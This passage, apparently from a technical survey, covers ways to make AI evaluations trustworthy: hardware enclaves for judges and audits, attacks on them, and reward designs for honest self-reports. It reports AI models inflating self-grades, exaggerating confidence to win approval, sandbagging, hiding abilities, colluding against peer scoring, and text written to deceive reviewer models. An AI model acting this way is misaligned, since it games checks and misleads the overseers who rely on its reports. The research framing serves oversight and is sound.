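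A redactable signature shows that the visible text is authentic, whereas an allow-list limits what the hidden text can do, mostly by restricting where data can go. Hidden code could still use permitted operations to recognise a safety test and answer more cautiously than usual. If the result in step 7 goes to the model's owner, hidden code could also encode some of the prompts in it.

The pilot fell short of this design, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini's code used proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code was therefore closed to inspection and outside the allow-list. The operating system inside the TEE was open source, and Google published its expected measurements, but outsiders couldn't reproduce individual builds because private signing keys went into them. Google's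 own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

All of these gaps required AVERI to trust Google, which also owned the model and the data centre. The TEE still made it harder for Google to see the prompts than an ordinary online service and a contract would have. Better tools might close some of the gaps. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) proposes verifiable limits on how programs from parties that distrust each other may interact and release data. It contrasts this with an existing platform, Cocos AI, whose manifest lists the programs and datasets in a TEE but doesn't restrict how data moves between them. Attestable builds could help with the operating system.

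The pilot protected the prompts and the weights, but not the judging. AVERI's staff evaluated the outputs after decrypting them, so nobody can use the attestation to check their verdicts. The TEE would not have prevented AVERI from publishing a kinder or harsher assessment if it had wanted to. Using human judges was still reasonable for a first test, since people may well judge harmful content better than a program does. Trask and colleagues give no safety scores for Gemini, so the pilot is mainly evidence that the procedure can work.

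The 2026 pilot is stronger evidence than a 2024 trial because both sides had something to lose. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) tested an earlier version of the software with the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than the hardware's speed.

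### Putting the scoring inside as well

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) scores the model's answers inside the TEE. The model's owner uploads encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and scoring code. The TEE runs them in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code from altering earlier measurements, and releases only one overall result. It then signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the weights, questions and scoring code, and publishes it in a public log.

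The protocol also prevents a company from passing an audit with a cautious version of its model and then giving customers a different one. The customer's TEE looks up the published audit and runs the weights only if their hash matches that of the audited model. It signs every reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. The same mechanism could link each of the coding judge's verdicts to that judge's results on an outsider's test.

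The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, which stored each weight in 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the tests without a TEE:

| | TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | No TEE, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
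| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the TEE than on the same number of cores without one, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because the TEE needed a larger rented machine. Running without a graphics processor added much more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure matches the price on four cores without a TEE. The TEE's price in the table is about 48 times that of a graphics processor. At the speed measured in the TEE, a judge would need almost an hour to write 6,000 tokens.

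The graphics processor ran the uncompressed model, which partly explains its higher accuracy. Compression matters for audits of large models because, in the protocol, a TEE can certify that a small compressed model came from the original, and the auditor can then test the compressed one. The certificate doesn't show that the compressed model behaves like the original. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE with a graphics processor would make it unnecessary to compress a model of this size.

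Their list of suitable benchmarks includes one that uses a judge model, but they didn't test it. They also designed their protocol for one kind of audit. *Cove* offers reusable building blocks for audits with several stages and parties, so developers don't have to redesign the chain of trust for each audit. It has a working implementation on Intel TDX.

Bicakci's design for grant applications is the closest to the coding judge. Its measurement covers the judge model, the rubric and the prompt template. The agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes in advance, and an independent verifier compares the TEE's attestation report with that list. Applicants never see the rubric but can learn that the agency used the approved one.

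Before an application reaches the TEE, a program outside it hashes the original file. It then removes hidden text, comments and invisible characters, hashes the cleaned version and writes a list of anything suspicious. The TEE checks the cleaned version's hash, assembles the prompt, runs the judge and signs this bundle:

E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

H_orig and H_can are the hashes of the original and the cleaned application. H_I is the hash of the full prompt, O is the judge's output, and H_O is its hash. M is the measurement, A is the attestation report, and τ is the time according to an outside authority.

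The cleaning program is a weak point because it runs outside the TEE, where an insider could make it drop a strong paragraph. An auditor can catch this by repeating the cleaning on the original file and comparing the result with H_can. Running the cleaning program inside the TEE would save the auditor that work. The program that redacts the coding agent's log could also run there and sign what it removed.

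A human panel makes the final decision. It sees the judge's scores next to the application and records where it disagrees with them. Bicakci has not built the system or measured its speed.

### An open model that answers agreed questions

A TEE can also run a judge that belongs to neither side. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the coding agent skips failing tests, but the logs contain customer data that the company can't share. The two sides agree on and sign a *plan* that specifies an open-weight model, its prompts, any additional code and the form of the answer. The company encrypts the logs for the TEE. The TEE checks the signatures, runs the plan and releases only an answer in the agreed form, such as a percentage or a yes or no.

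Limiting the form of the answer protects the company even if the model misbehaves. If an ordinary program lets only "yes" or "no" out of the trusted hardware, each run reveals at most one bit of information. Many runs could still reveal a lot, so the plan should also limit the number of runs.

Both sides can inspect an open model, which gives each a good reason to accept it. But the company can practise against its own copy, so the TEE should pick one of several models at random. Each side can also put its own secret filter in front of the model to look for planted instructions. Because the other side can't inspect this filter, the filter should be able to read the logs but output nothing but a warning.

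The model will sometimes flag an innocent case. The company can then propose a second question that would clear it, such as whether the skipped test belonged to a retired service. If the auditor agrees to the question, the TEE runs it on the same private data without exposing the logs to the auditor.

The design works in a demonstration, but no one with a real interest in defeating it has tried to. It also covers only the logs that the company uploads. To check for others, the auditor needs some access to the company's systems and has to return periodically, since the company could start withholding some logs after the first visit.

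### How much slower a judge runs

The figures for TEEs vary a great deal, partly because some describe older hardware and partly because not everyone who gives a figure has measured it:

| Set-up | Overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Double-blind evaluation of Gemini | Under 5% computation | Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia blog post |
| Ordinary use of a large model on graphics processors | About 7% to 11% more time | Measured |
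| The same, while an auditor records the model's internal values | 33% to 38% more time | Measured |
| Attestable Audits, TEE without a graphics processor | 2.2 times the price of the same cores without a TEE | Measured |
| Attestable Audits, future version with a graphics processor | As little as 5 times | Expected by Schnabl and colleagues |
| Grant evaluation | None given | Not built |

The second and third rows come from *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), which describes tests by Pour Demain, a policy institute in Brussels. The tests ran on the servers of Tinfoil, which sells TEE hosting and published the account. One of the models was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight graphics processors. A judge of that size is therefore practical in a TEE, though Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need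 far larger clusters.

The overhead comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor. The graphics processor itself runs at almost full speed. Normally the main processor sends one instruction per token, and the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of hundreds of operations. The auditor's software has to switch this recording off to copy out the model's internal values, so the main processor sends every operation separately and the encryption slows each one down.

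Recording internal values is slow even without a TEE. In one test, switching off the replay increased the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds, and adding the TEE increased it to 2.114 seconds. A judge that only reads a log and writes a verdict can keep the replay on, so its operator should expect an overhead near 10%. This adds far less time than a zero-knowledge proof, which takes minutes of computation even for a much smaller judge.

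### When the hardware itself fails

Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE can be trusted if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude, because one would need the other's help to cheat. Amazon is both the cloud provider and the chip maker for its Nitro Enclaves. Even when the companies are separate, the argument assumes that the chip's protection works, and researchers have broken it several times since 2025.

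Anyone relying on the evaluation has to trust the chip maker in any case, because it holds the keys that certify each chip and writes the lowest layers of firmware, which outsiders can't rebuild from source. But every customer of a given chip gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. The attestation also includes the firmware's security version, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws.

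A correct measurement doesn't help if the measured software is itself flawed. Trask and colleagues give the example of a TEE that allows remote logins, so an administrator can change the code after the chip has signed its report. They also hope that in the future a TEE would halt at once if a model under test altered its own weights or sandbox, because the hash would stop matching. The remote login example casts doubt on this, since the TEE would halt only if the software kept measuring itself after start-up.

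Other failures lie in the chip or its firmware, and an attacker can exploit some of them without physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) reports that the software that manages an AMD server's virtual machines could read and change the memory of a protected one, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* shows that such software could extract data from protected machines on AMD processors, a flaw to which AMD has assigned an official identifier. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes that the company has released or plans to release for a separate firmware flaw that could compromise the integrity of protected machines. Researchers also found that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent this by following its guidance when they write software to run inside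 the TEE.

Attacks by someone with physical access to the server are harder to fix than flaws that a firmware update can patch. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack they had used to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date. With such a key, a dishonest operator could run a different judge outside the TEE and still present valid evidence. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the protected virtual machine.

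Neither chip maker treated this as a fault in its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel had responded similarly to two attacks on older memory. However, the companies do sometimes mitigate attacks they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates against another physical attack, which its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also describes as outside the threat model.

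In September 2026, a few days after Google announced its pilot, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reported a cheap attack that interferes with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers. The attack can also forge attestation reports on Intel TDX, which the pilot had used. The attacker needs control of the server and physical access to it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The owner of a data centre already has both, though an outside hacker would find them difficult to get.

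There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind, and a large cloud company would risk a lot by attacking its own customers. But a TEE is meant to keep out the machine's owner, so an operator that runs the judge on its own servers gives outsiders rather weak evidence, however good the attestation looks. It would be better for the operator to rent a TEE from a company with no stake in the verdict, in a building where the operator's staff can't reach the server.

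For an important verdict, the operator could also run the judge in TEEs from two manufacturers and compare the results. An attacker would then have to break both to get a false verdict accepted. But breaking either one would reveal the log and the weights, as Schnabl and colleagues note, so using two makes most sense when the judge's weights are public and the log contains no secrets. The two kinds of chip may also round differently, so a borderline verdict can differ without tampering.

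In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more thorough remedy. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. They want the design to be open source and strong enough to resist a hostile state. Nobody has built it yet, and they expect early versions to be less secure.

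### Genuine attestations of bad verdicts

Even flawless hardware shows only that a particular judge read a particular input and returned a certain verdict. The confident note in entry 4 of the coding log is as persuasive to a judge inside a TEE as to one outside. Bicakci's cleaning program can remove an instruction in white text, but not a misleading sentence that any reader can see, and Bicakci expects applicants to find hiding places it doesn't check. If the rubric doesn't cover skipped tests, the TEE will sign an "accept" for a fix whose most important test never ran.

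An operator can also misuse a working TEE by discarding verdicts. Whoever starts the TEE can shut it down, so an operator that gets a "reject" could run the same judge again and file only the bundle that contains an "accept". Every signature in that bundle would be valid. Fixing the random seed in advance makes most reruns pointless, but the operator could still withhold a "reject" and claim that the machine had crashed.

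The TEE can't easily count its own earlier runs. Schnabl and colleagues start each session with empty memory to prevent leaks between users, so someone outside the TEE has to keep the count. For the coding agent, the recorder could encrypt the log, give the decryption key to an attested TEE only once, and publish an entry each time it releases a key. After a real crash, the operator would have to ask for a second release, which would also appear in the public record.

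## Incentives that remain when evaluator and report are separate

Even if an operator redacts the log, commits to an unrelated judge and runs it in tamper-proof hardware, the coding agent still writes the report, and training on the verdicts still pressures it to persuade the judge. To reduce this pressure, the developer has to change what the agent gains from its report.

### When a model grades its own work

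A model has the strongest incentive to inflate the grade it gives its own work when that grade is also its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. It compared three arrangements. In the first, the reward was the answer's score against a reference. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

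A model in the third arrangement gets the most reward by giving itself a 1 every time. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its real score stayed near 0.05. Its real score was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. The gap between the average grade and the average score was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and exploit the grading at the same time.

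When the grade no longer affected the reward, the inflation disappeared on arithmetic and film reviews, but grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high. Some of that excess may come from the measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and can give a decent summary a low score. The models were small and had only one simple way to cheat. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate even a grade that doesn't affect its reward, if it has information that people will use the grade to decide whether to deploy it.

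### Scoring rules and the approval bar

A developer who wants honest statements of confidence can reward accuracy. A *scoring rule* compares a stated probability r with what later happens. It is *strictly proper* if the reporter can get its best expected score only by stating the probability it really believes. The Brier score is a common example. Its loss is (r − y)², where y is 1 if the fix works and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent believes that the fix works with probability p, its expected loss is

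p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting r = p. If it believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.8, its expected loss rises from 0.24 to 0.28.

Now suppose the company also uses this number to decide whether to adopt a fix without human review. A working fix saves two hours and a broken one costs three, so adopting a fix pays off on average if p is above 0.6. The agent gains from approval too, perhaps because its developer counts approved runs as successes. If approval is worth 0.04 to the agent, measured in Brier loss, the agent maximises

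−(r − p)² + 0.04 · q(r)

where q(r) is the chance of approval after a report of r.

If the company approves every report of 0.6 or more, an agent that believes 0.45 loses 0.0225 by claiming 0.6 but gains 0.04 from the approval. An agent with any belief between 0.4 and 0.6 benefits from doing this, so the company adopts fixes on which it loses time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no useful approval rule avoids the conflict. A rule that ignores the report keeps it honest but doesn't separate good fixes from bad ones. If the chance of approval equals the report, every agent adds 0.02 to its true belief. The company could subtract the 0.02, but it would still approve a fix with a 30% chance of working about a third of the time. Any rule that perfectly separates good fixes from bad ones will make some of the reports false.

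Because the company can predict the exaggeration, it can set the bar to allow for it. The bar belongs where exaggerating from 0.6 costs exactly as much as approval is worth:

(bar − 0.6)² = 0.04, so bar = 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

| Agent's belief | Cost of claiming 0.8 | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | Not approved |
| 0.59 | 0.0441 | 0.59 | Not approved |
| 0.61 | 0.0361 | 0.80 | Approved |
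| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | Approved |
| 0.90 | No need to claim 0.8 | 0.90 | Approved |

The company now approves the same fixes it would approve if it could read the agent's beliefs, and it doesn't need to know how often the agent's fixes work. The bar depends on the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another common choice, the bar is about 0.73 for the same threshold and stake.

The bar can be gradual. Under the Brier score, the company could approve nothing below 0.7, everything from 0.8 upwards, and a random share that rises evenly in between. A slightly gentler slope would cause only a few errors, mostly on fixes close to the 0.6 threshold, where an error does little harm.

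A report of 0.8 can now stand for any belief from 0.6 to 0.8. This does no harm if the company uses the number only for approval, but it misleads anyone who takes the number at face value, such as an insurer setting a premium. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the developer could restore honest numbers by charging the agent 0.04 for each approval, which cancels the agent's gain from being approved, but this would not improve the approval decisions.

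### Unknown stakes and missing outcomes

The company has to know what approval is worth to the agent. If the true value is 0.09 and the bar is at 0.8, the company approves every fix with a belief above 0.5. If the value is 0.01, it rejects sound fixes with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7. A developer who adds two explicit rewards together can see their ratio, but a company that buys a finished agent probably can't.

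No approval bar works if approval is worth too much to the agent. An agent that believes 0.6 can exaggerate at most to 1, for an expected penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If approval is worth 0.25, any agent that believes more than 0.5 gains by claiming certainty. The company could approve a random 64% of the fixes that the agent reports as certain, which reduces the expected value of approval to 0.16. Again, only agents that believe more than 0.6 would then gain by claiming certainty, but the company would lose 36% of the good fixes. The developer would do better to give accuracy more weight in training.

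Somebody also has to find out later whether the fix worked, even if the company didn't approve it, because the agent's score always depends on the outcome. Hidden tests can check this for code. But nobody may ever learn whether a long research report was sound, or whether an action the company blocked would have done damage. Even when outcomes are known, small exaggerations take a long time to detect. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting one of 0.02 takes about 100 times as many as detecting one of 0.2. The model also covers only one report about one yes-or-no outcome, while a real agent makes many claims in each log and submits another the next day.

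*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests the theory's prediction that reports will cluster just above the bar. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 arithmetic, factual and programming questions up to 32 times each, and a program then picked the answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for clearing the bar. The model normally got 72 of the questions right less than 70% of the time. On these, with the bar at 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. Selecting for accuracy alone halved the Brier loss, and adding a large bonus raised it by 41% from that halved level. Two other model families showed the same pattern.

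The selection program was designed to reward clearing the bar, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The "confidence" was the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer, and the model doesn't choose these probabilities to win approval. Its stated confidence was useless, at 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest. The experiment therefore confirms what selection does to a set of reports, but it doesn't show that models learn to exaggerate in training. The only support for that is a proof covering one common class of training methods. It shows that when an agent starts out reporting honestly, a training step raises its average report on tasks where its true confidence is below the bar.

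Lovén and colleagues propose that one model do the work and a second, the critic, state the confidence. The developer rewards the critic only for accuracy, so approval doesn't increase its reward and the company can move the bar back to 0.6. The proof assumes that the critic can estimate the chance of success as well as the working model can. A critic with small errors can look well calibrated and still misjudge many borderline fixes. Halving its typical error cuts the extra Brier loss to a quarter but only halves the number of fixes on the wrong side of the bar.

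### Confessions

Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI keep one model in both roles but reward its second report separately. After the model answers, they ask it for a *confession* that lists what the answer should have achieved, states whether it did, and notes any doubts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its answer even if it confesses to cheating. The coding agent could therefore get one reward for passing the tests and another for admitting that it had skipped a test.

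The method can work even if the judge is sometimes fooled. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest confession still earns more on average as long as the judge can confirm it more than half the time. Confirming an honest confession is usually easy, because the judge only has to check the one fault that the model points out.

To test this, Barak and colleagues trained a model to write sentences with a set number of words, graded by a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge missed more and more of these failures as training went on. The same judge also graded the confessions, but they became more accurate over time, until the model admitted to nearly all of its failures.

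Training also improved confessions on most tests of misbehaviour that the model hadn't trained on. The model was more likely to say outright that its misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, although a model that had merely become more thorough would show the same change. Confessions got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the instructions said that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Most of the incomplete confessions were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. In this test the model had a stake in the evaluators' conclusion, which is the situation Africa and Ting worry about.

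A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues objects that confessions won't help with misbehaviour that people would struggle to notice. A model could subtly tamper with a measurement and then confess only to something trivial. To find out what the confession leaves out, the judge would have to examine the whole answer, which is as hard as judging it without a confession. The word-counting experiment doesn't address this objection, since anyone can check a word count. Barak and colleagues themselves say that a model may answer questions honestly but not volunteer what people didn't think to ask.

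The method also depends on the agent not being penalized for confessing. If the company rejects a fix because of a confession and the developer counts the rejection against the agent, the agent loses its main reward by confessing. The company can still act on confessions if the agent's reward comes from something else, such as hidden tests. Della Penna makes the same separation between a decision and the label that determines an adviser's pay.

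### An adapter that reports on the main model

A critic needs access to the working model's knowledge, and building both from the same weights is one way to provide it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to act as an honest reviewer. The adapter is off while the main model works, so it can't affect the work. The operator then switches it on, and the altered model reviews the answer and ends its review with "pass" or "fail".

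The researchers trained adapters for several models on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each example, they gave Claude the main model's responses with and without a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour. This gave Claude information that wasn't in the answer alone, so the adapter could match the examples better by using the main model's internal state than by guessing from the text.

They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in a reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that give countries' populations in brackets. An outsider cannot know that this is an exploit.

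| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The adapter's reviews often described the invented quirk, which suggests it drew on what the main model had learned. A version trained without examples of reward exploitation did equally well. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for the review, so the figures may be slightly too high. The adapter was also poor at catching made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. The researchers suspect a model may invent a number without registering that it is false. For the same reason, if the coding agent misreads the complaint without realizing it, an adapter built on it will probably make the same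 mistake.

The adapter reads the whole conversation, so someone can also write text to deceive it. An automated attacker that targeted the adapter directly got a harmful answer past the review after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review instructions protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts but didn't help a Gemma model. If a developer rewards the main model for passing the review, training might produce such text without any attacker.

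### Scoring reports against each other

Scoring rules need an outcome, and confessions need a judge that can confirm them. *Peer prediction* needs neither. It scores a report by how well it helps to predict what other models report about the same question. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, A_t, before and after reading another model's answer, A_s. The author of A_s receives

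log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

If reading A_s raises the probability of A_t from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If A_s is misleading and the probability drops to 0.1, the score is −0.69. Every model's answer is scored against the others this way. If all the models start from the same background beliefs, no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to lie. If their beliefs differ, this still nearly holds when the group is large and varied.

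Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then restored most of the lost accuracy by retraining it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better than the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion. A weak expert can be an advantage because it can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads. A misleading answer therefore makes its prediction worse than it would a strong expert's, and lowers the author's score more.

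The method can work less well with stronger experts. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for ordinary judging by a model of that size. Results also varied by subject, with the correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics being 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An operator should therefore test the method on questions with known answers before relying on it.

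Collusion is the main weakness, because the guarantee covers only a model that lies alone. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored better when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Models can also agree on a wrong answer without colluding, since even models from different developers share many errors.

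Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, have a model decide whether two reports describe the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% and rejects 70%, the score is 0.5. An agent can't expect to raise the score by distorting its own report, because distortion can only remove information about the source. When the researchers manipulated the reports, this measure still separated faithful from problematic ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for ordinary judges.

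Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if agents add material that overlaps but doesn't help. For example, two coding agents could open their reports with the same irrelevant detail from the customer's complaint. Their reports would be easier to match, so both agents would score higher without disclosing anything more about the fix. Either version of peer prediction also requires at least two reports on the same work, so the company would have to pay a second agent to inspect the repository.

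### Whether a strategic report can add anything to testing

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that a model's self-report adds nothing to testing if the model chooses the report strategically. The theory describes an agent by which inputs it can tell apart. If an agent makes at least as many distinctions as its evaluator does, it can work out which inputs look the same to the evaluator and answer as if it couldn't tell them apart either. A model that hides an ability can therefore say exactly what a model without the ability would say. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is hiding something, and a model would deny it either way, the chance is still 10% after the denial. If the model claims to have an ability, the evaluator still has to test the claim.

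This holds for the reporter that Mahran describes, but real reporters differ from it. In the theory, the agent can choose any reply, even if working out which one would deceive the evaluator is beyond its ability. A real model may make mistakes when it tries to work this out. The theory also includes no penalty for lying. A scoring rule does penalize lying, so the company can use partly false reports to approve the right fixes before anyone knows the outcome. The report is informative only because a test will follow, but the company receives it before the test, when it has to decide.

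Mahran also analyses what an evaluator could learn by testing every case, but a real operator can run only some of the tests, and an honest report can show where to look. The results concern a model's abilities, while much of what an operator wants to know is about conduct, such as whether the agent skipped a test during a particular run. A separate recorder can establish that regardless of what the agent writes. If the agent admits that it skipped the test for invoices dated the 31st, someone can confirm it in a minute, but if it writes that it skipped nothing, the operator still has to make the same checks as it would without a report.
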